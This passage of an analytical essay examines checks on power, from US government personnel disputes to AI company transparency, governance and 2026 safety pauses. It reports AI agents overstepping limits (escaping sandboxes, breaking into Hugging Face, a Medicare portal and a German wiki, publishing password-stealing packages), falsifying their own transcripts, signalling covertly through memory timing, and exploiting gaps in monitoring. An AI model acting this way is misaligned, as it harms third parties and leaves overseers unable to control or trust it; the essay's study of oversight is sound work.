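| Get Department of Government Efficiency staff into restricted systems at USAID, the foreign aid agency | Two security officials | Not stopped |
| Get the department's staff into Social Security records | The agency's acting head, then a judge | Delayed by about eleven weeks |
| Dismiss about 25,000 recently hired or promoted staff | Unions and judges | Mostly not stopped |
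| Take job protection from about 50,000 posts | A 2024 regulation | Delayed by about a year |
| Remove Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission | Lower courts | Not stopped |
| Remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve Board | Courts at every level | Stopped |

The two USAID officials reportedly refused the efficiency department access in February 2025. The administration put them on leave, the department's staff got in, and by July the government had shut the agency. At Social Security, the acting head left after a similar dispute. A judge then barred the department's staff from most personal records, until the Supreme Court restored their access in June. Both cases resemble the version of the ten-official example in which the leader can replace each person who refuses, so that refusal provides almost no restraint.

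The government made most of its staff cuts without needing anyone to carry out a shocking order. It offered employees months of pay to resign, and more than 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, most of them voluntarily by the administration's count. Some presumably left because they objected to what was happening. An official who resigns in protest may briefly embarrass the president but can no longer delay later orders.

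A federal judge in California ordered the government to reinstate thousands of the recent hires in March 2025, but the Supreme Court suspended his order in April. In September he ruled that the government had directed the dismissals unlawfully, but he didn't order it to give the jobs back, partly because so many of the workers had moved on. The six months between his rulings had the same effect as persuading a veto player to accept the dismissals.

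Delay was more useful against the reclassification of civil servants. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category for civil servants with influence over policy, which would have made them much easier to dismiss. President Biden cancelled it, and in 2024 his administration issued a regulation to make it harder to bring back. The second Trump administration then had to go through formal rule-making, and did not publish its final rule until February 2026. The year's delay gave opponents time to organise and prepare lawsuits, but did not stop the rule.

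The heads of independent agencies had stronger legal protection than ordinary civil servants. A 1935 Supreme Court precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed Congress to require that a president have a good reason, such as neglect of duty, to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court overruled it six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The same day, it voted five to four to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) describes this as an exception to the general rule.

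For more than a year before those rulings, the courts had to decide who would hold each office while the cases were pending. The Supreme Court repeatedly used emergency orders to let Trump's removals take effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One removal helped leave the board that hears dismissed civil servants' appeals without a quorum for months, just as the number of appeals was rising sharply. Slaughter was out of office for most of the fifteen months after her dismissal, although the 1935 precedent still stood.

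In Cook's case, by contrast, a district judge let her keep her seat during the lawsuit and an appeal court declined to intervene, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* recounts. The government then had to persuade the Supreme Court to let it remove her, and she kept voting on interest rates in the meantime.

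## Whether secrecy inside institutions protects the public or the institution

Judges could keep Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve because President Trump had announced her dismissal on social media. Courts, legislators and reporters can't do much about an order they never hear of.

But staff also keep secrets from their leaders. In the example of the president's list, an analyst who doesn't mention the agency's travel records keeps the president from learning about them. This protects the journalists, much as tax collectors' ignorance protected Scott's villagers. If the agency then classifies the order, it keeps the judge from learning about it. Whether secrecy benefits the public therefore depends largely on who is kept ignorant.

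### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified military records and interviewed former officers to find out how close US nuclear forces had come to disaster. Purcell (1999), reviewing the book for a military health journal, explains that Sagan compared two theories. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and failures spread quickly. High-reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology for a very long time with hardly any serious failures. Nuclear weapons looked like good evidence for high-reliability theory, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

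Sagan found false alarms in the records of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots heard the signal to take off and ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. A few days later, a satellite came over the horizon while radar operators were running a test tape of a simulated attack, and they reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida.

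Extra safety measures could add dangers too. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, partly to check that nobody had destroyed the station. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station, commanders in the United States might have mistaken its sudden silence for a Soviet attack.

In the abstract of his conference talk *Limits of safety*, Sagan blames complexity, failures that spread quickly, and the "parochial interests" of people inside the organisation, which limit what it learns. A unit that reports its own near-accident invites an inspection and may damage its commander's career. Sagan found that field reports could be unreliable for this reason, and that senior officers could treat a near-accident as proof that the safeguards worked. Military secrecy also made it harder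 for one unit to learn from another's mistakes. Generals and the civilians who decided how many armed bombers to keep in the air went on giving dangerous orders because nobody had told them about the danger.

High-reliability theorists thought Sagan had misdescribed them. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte objected that they had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described some organisations that did unusually well, without promising that others could copy them. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm's *The Arrogance of Optimism* (1995) gives an example from a carrier, where a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere while they searched for it, and the next day the sailor's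 superiors praised him at a ceremony.

The nuclear record doesn't settle the argument. None of the events Sagan found led to a nuclear explosion, but that could be due to good safeguards or luck, and nobody knows how many errors went unrecorded. But La Porte thought high reliability depended partly on outside groups with enough information to notice when performance slipped, so even the more optimistic theory gives little support to an institution that wants to be the only judge of its own safety.

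### What AI companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score AI companies on openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can build many products on.) The researchers check 100 items, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from, how it tested for risks and how people use the model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen companies. Seven sent in reports on their main model, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic.

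The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but only 40 in 2025, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and to the list of companies. The range of scores is more informative than the average. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best scores in 2023 were between 47 and 54. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can evidently tell the public a great deal and stay in business, though most have chosen not to.

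Who a company sells to seems to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they built their models. A bank's lawyers may block the purchase of a model until they know what is in its training data, whereas few people ask that before using a chatbot.

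The index can't measure how open companies are about their most advanced work because it covers only released models. The December 2025 edition scored OpenAI on o3, which had come out in April. A company could score 100 while revealing nothing about an unreleased model its engineers were using. The index also gives credit for publishing a fact, even though outsiders often can't check whether it is true.

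### How much anyone knows about internal AI research

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deception, is the most detailed collection of public figures on how developers are delegating AI research to AI agents. They are handing over first the work, then the checking of the work, and eventually the decisions. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time, and Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. OpenAI, which uses a different measure, found that its research organisation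 used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

All these figures come from the companies, which choose what to count and when to publish it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a claim from anonymous sources quoted by Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than anything the public can use. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

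The companies' own leaders can't see everything either. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million.

This is less serious than it sounds, because most transcripts are routine and software checks far more of them than people do. But people mainly read the transcripts that the software flags. If the software misses one serious problem in ten, reviewers who see only flagged transcripts will miss at least one in ten, however good they are. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers do.

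The speed of a response also matters. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If thousands of flags arrived at once, the delay could be much longer.

This kind of internal opacity differs from an analyst's silence about travel records because the analyst has judged that the president shouldn't have the information. Nobody at Anthropic has made a judgement about the millions of transcripts that no person reads, which could include a harmful instruction from the chief executive as easily as an agent's mistake.

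*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that companies had often not applied safeguards to the models they used internally. Chan and Manning wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who both wrote in a personal capacity. The group urgently asked for more transparency about how far AI development is automated, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). Senior staff rarely ask governments to scrutinize their own employers. The request suggests that competition, as well as a wish to hide things, keeps companies from disclosing more voluntarily.

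Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to set a reporting standard. Companies would plant flaws in AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and report how many got past both automated checks and human reviewers. Airport security tests its staff similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Companies would also list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and report any that an agent made anyway. They would give some of this information to the government in confidence.

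Apollo sells monitoring software and is trying to place its staff inside AI companies as evaluators, so it would benefit from stricter oversight. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't affect the figures, which the companies published themselves.

### Two intrusions in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August and didn't tell the Australian government until September. Until then, the people running the portal couldn't look for the weakness or work out whose information was at risk.

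The July intrusion into Hugging Face came to light differently because the victim noticed it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet but found an unknown software flaw and got out. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* adds that OpenAI hadn't noticed until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

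According to Arnold and Llerena, nobody outside OpenAI knew in July how strong the barriers were, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, or whether there had been earlier warnings. In August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. About 1,200 agents had been involved, roughly 700 of them had joined the attack, and some had falsified their own transcripts. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, published in War on the Rocks, describes how the agents found a way to communicate and how some planted hidden tripwires to observe what they took to be the system grading them.

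The investigation also changed the explanation for the agents' behavior. In July they seemed to have been stealing the answers to their test, but in August METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked. Such corrections are a good reason to let outsiders read the evidence, because a developer that designed its safeguards around the wrong motive might fail to fix the real problem.

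Outsiders could check much more about Hugging Face than about Medicare. Hugging Face had fresh records of its own to compare with OpenAI's account, and two outside groups examined the agents' behaviour. The Australian government could check which files had been opened three months earlier, but OpenAI held the record of what its agent had been doing and why. Even the August investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They worked under an agreement with the company, InfoCom reports, and had so much evidence that they needed AI to analyse it.

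These two incidents are known because a victim or the company spoke up. In a third case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered it after OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. There could be others that nobody has found. The Hugging Face reports are a poor guide to the usual level of openness, because the victim had made that break-in public before OpenAI said anything.

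### Good reasons for secrecy

Some secrets protect the public, such as how a company guards its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Publishing those details would help a thief copy the weights and get the model without paying to develop it. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, which would give it fuller access to American models than the US government has. If he's right, the companies' secrecy is keeping information from their own regulators but failing to keep it from spies.

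Some information is dangerous to publish. Criminals could have used the software flaw that OpenAI's agents found until somebody fixed it, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might remain dangerous indefinitely. This danger justifies leaving out details, sometimes only for a few weeks, but it doesn't justify hiding that an incident happened.

A stronger argument for secrecy is that it protects candour. An engineer who expects every doubt to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit may stop writing doubts down, and a company may stop looking for problems it would have to announce. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments if it has to report only what they find and no law sets how thorough they must be. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds this fault in California's rules on internal use, since a developer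 can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. Badly designed disclosure rules could therefore leave everyone knowing less, including the company's own leaders.

But a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can give the same reasons, and a reader can't tell the motive from a blacked-out page. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of a developer so far, METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic used for safety, a total that seems unlikely to help anyone steal a model, but the two sides dropped this partway through.

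### Telling a regulator in confidence

One compromise, long used in aviation, is to give the full account to somebody who can act on it but has to keep the details private. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that lets pilots report their mistakes. NASA removes their names and circulates the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report.

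AI law falls short of this. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same definition of a reportable incident, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it covered the Hugging Face incident. Three of its four categories apply only if someone was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, which the developer may not know until after an investigation.

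| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Mostly incidents that injure or kill people | "Serious incidents", which the Commission takes to include serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Models the company never releases | Covered, if large enough | Unclear |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency office | The EU's AI Office |
| Staff with specific protection | Those whose job is to manage the gravest risks | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act |

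OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. LawAI says that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry of software written in the Ruby language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. LawAI also says that OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. In California the public sees only a yearly summary, and the state can't pass a report on to other developers whose systems might have the same fault, so those developers may go unwarned, as TWA's pilots did in 1974.

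Outside experts can also work inside a company. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* describes a four-month trial in which six people from Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by OpenAI's models, with access to some of the company's code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI may remove confidential material and some of the evidence from their reports, but it can't remove a conclusion because it's unfavourable. The rule is sensible, although readers will have to trust Apollo where OpenAI has removed the evidence.

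Confidential access is less useful if it ends too soon. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before its public release, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports.

The recipient also has to be independent. CAISI, which Apollo would put in charge of the new standard, has $10 million a year and no permanent director. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials say the government has asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A confidential report to such a body might help the government deal with a reckless company, but it would not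 restrain a president who was misusing AI, and it might show him which company had the most useful model. To help restrain him, the reports would have to reach a court or a legislature. Wider circulation makes leaks more likely, and governments do not always keep secrets well. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

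### Staff who speak up

Institutions choose what to include in their official reports, so outsiders also depend on employees who disagree with those choices. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, and it defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who discovered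 that the chief executive was using a model to sway an election would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Congress has passed no equivalent for AI workers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommended one in August, and Wiblin sees signs that the Congress elected in November might support it with a veto-proof majority.

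Whistleblower protection works only while some people know enough to report wrongdoing. A company whose AI agents do the research, check it and summarise it for a few executives will have fewer such people, and those who remain may see only the summaries.

Government employees who handle secrets have less freedom to disclose them than company employees do. An analyst at a US intelligence agency who saw the order for the president's list could take it to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and through that office to the intelligence committees in Congress. If she gave classified information to a newspaper, the law wouldn't protect her, and prosecutors could charge her. Going to the inspector general is safer, but presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025.

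## Whether AI companies restrain themselves

Leung argued in 2018 that AI companies would behave well because misbehaviour would cost them money. OpenAI and Anthropic are a favourable test of that idea because both also wrote limits on their pursuit of profit into their legal structures. If self-restraint fails at these two, it will probably also fail at companies that never promised it.

### Five days at OpenAI

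OpenAI began as a nonprofit lab in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this arrangement, which let a majority of the directors dismiss him without asking investors or staff.

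On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he hadn't been consistently candid with them, and gave few details. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company but had no seat on the board, and its executives heard the news only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors negotiated with him, then hired someone else as chief executive. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would run a new AI lab at Microsoft. The next day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By late Tuesday the directors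 had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four who had dismissed him kept a seat.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could go without losing their incomes. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so if the directors had held out, Altman and most of the researchers could have continued much the same work there. Microsoft had no duty to the nonprofit's mission, and the board would have been left overseeing a company with few staff.

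The staff had a financial reason to sign, since they held valuable shares and had been about to sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. But many were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board wouldn't explain itself. Signing carried little risk once most of their colleagues had signed, which resembles Singh's account of officers who join whichever side looks likely to win. Nobody knows how many would have signed if they had owned no shares. The people with the most leverage all stood to lose money if Altman stayed away, and nobody with similar leverage stood to gain.

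A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, so this wasn't a clear case of profit defeating safety. But the directors' legal power failed the first time they used it against him. Staff refusal, which usually restrains a chief executive, protected him in this case.

### What the attorneys general required

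In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer control it. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

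The restructuring went through in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general attached conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
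- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

These terms are stricter than anything the company had offered. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking their own decisions. The terms may not last, either. Fried, who has studied the structures of both companies, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it hurt the company's share price in a stock market flotation.

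Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to undo the restructuring in court. He wanted the company to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit and to remove Altman. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

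Musk also owns a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Madison expected ambitious people to check each other for selfish reasons, so he might not have objected to Musk's motives. The lawsuit did force OpenAI to defend itself in public for three weeks, but rivals sue when it serves their interests, and Musk sued after the deadline had passed.

### Anthropic's trust

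During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said she thought it could happen.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an unusual second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. It holds a single share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. By late 2023 it had elected only one director, and its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026.

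The seven co-founders control most other votes through another special share, which they own through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined. The share disappears when most of the founders have left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

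The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace those who refused. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required was to grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, explains that this override was meant to protect stockholders if the experiment went wrong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi about the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

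This protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its own leaders. If the trustees decided that Amodei was taking reckless risks, their directors could dismiss him, but the founders and employees might then override the Trust. The employees would own shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so they would have much the same reasons to back him as OpenAI's staff had to back Altman.

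According to thezvi, the trustees' choices so far also suggest that they care more about general good management than about AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. The company pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would eventually require something similar.

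Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

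Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that the science of testing models was too uncertain to show clearly when one had crossed a danger line, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The argument about competitors is serious, because if the most careful developer stops, people will use models from less careful ones.

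Critics replied that a promise to be careful is most useful when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the extra reporting but worried that risk could now rise in small steps without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition is also hard to meet. With rivals as close as Cotra found them, Anthropic will seldom have a lead that everyone would call significant, and it judges for itself whether it has one.

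Under Anthropic's structure, the board approved changes to the policy and only had to consult the Trust, whose appointees didn't yet hold a majority of board seats.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier work within seven months of Transformer's report on the new policy, which was headlined *The end of voluntary pauses*.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
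|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release (August) | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | About 20% more computing power for monitoring |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments (August) | Its models' intrusions into three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | Not known |
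| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use with its most capable models (September) | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training without live internet access |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved | A flagship release |

Each company made these decisions without an order from a court or regulator. The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept smaller runs going to test its new safeguards, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The monitoring is a more lasting burden than the pause, because OpenAI has to keep devoting computing power to it. Monitoring models that use 100,000 chips takes the equivalent of about 20,000 more.

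OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of agents attack its defences. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one experiment, agents meant to be isolated exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI fixed the faults it found, resumed on 1 October and has since trained its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages.

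The pause did some good, but OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a fault that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the faults affecting its safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* in October 2026.

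Eleven days is also a short time. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a bigger sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a release that customers were expecting. But by late October thezvi was already looking forward to GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have lost one version and a few months of sales.

### Pressure from staff

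In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Someone could sign a statement this cautious without wanting their employer to stop anything now.

Sceptics suspected the signatories of wanting regulation that would shut out competitors, or of advertising how powerful their products were. O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He may well be right, but sincere employees can still work for a company that profits from what they ask for, as Peltzman's account of drug regulation suggests.

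Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He reportedly left before his shares had vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of doing it for money. Sharma and Monalisa report in The Indian Express that some researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning.

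Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time, so it could easily do without one of them. OpenAI's staff got what they demanded in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave together and had another employer to go to. Researchers who want the whole industry to slow down have no such alternative, because any lab that hired them to build frontier models would be in the same race.

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. Apollo's trial at OpenAI and METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic give an early idea of what such evaluators might be able to see and publish.

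Anthropic made no unilateral commitment on the pace of development. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus six weeks later that its core plan was "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The prospectus doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's essay, because he had asked for a slowdown that everyone joined. But in the meantime the company would be accelerating the work that worried him most.

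Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, argues more broadly that Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, yet chose to build it while believing it could threaten human survival, a choice no electorate approved. In a September interview with CBS, he said he would accept "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by a group of democracies, but that it would take years to arrange. He has also written that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. If both estimates are right, the oversight could come too late. Still, he has a fair reason for not simply handing control to one government, which he fears could abuse the technology as easily as a company could.

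### Why a company might hold back

Leaders may hold back because they think going ahead would be wrong, or because they fear lawsuits and losing customers' trust. They may also hope that good behaviour now will keep stricter regulation away. Any of these motives could have produced the pauses of 2026, and a chief executive could easily have all of them at once.

If conscience were the main reason AI companies restrain themselves, they would do so even when nobody was watching. They would protect their internal models as carefully as their public ones, and would sometimes stop before anything had gone wrong. Chan and Manning claim that companies often left safeguards off internal models, which counts against this explanation. The best evidence for it is that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company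 that cared only about sales might have done the same. A better test would be whether a company withheld a model that its customers loved and that endangered only people other than those customers.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge is some evidence of their motives. It weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, since Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion at the flotation price of $83 a share, and keeping a fifth would leave him roughly $4 billion. The pledge also doesn't weaken any wish for influence.

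Fear of lawsuits and lost trust should make AI companies restrain themselves after accidents with identifiable victims. The August pauses fit this quite well, because they followed break-ins at organisations that could sue or complain in public. The same fear would protect much less against a gradual concentration of power, which leaves no particular victim who could sue.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, doubts that fear of liability restrains companies enough today. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he cites the makers of tobacco, asbestos and opioids, who paid out profits to shareholders for years and never fully compensated the public. He would start with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. If a state adopted this rule and companies there became more cautious than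 those elsewhere, that would be good evidence that liability affects how companies behave. Meta's experience suggests how slow the present system can be. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue.

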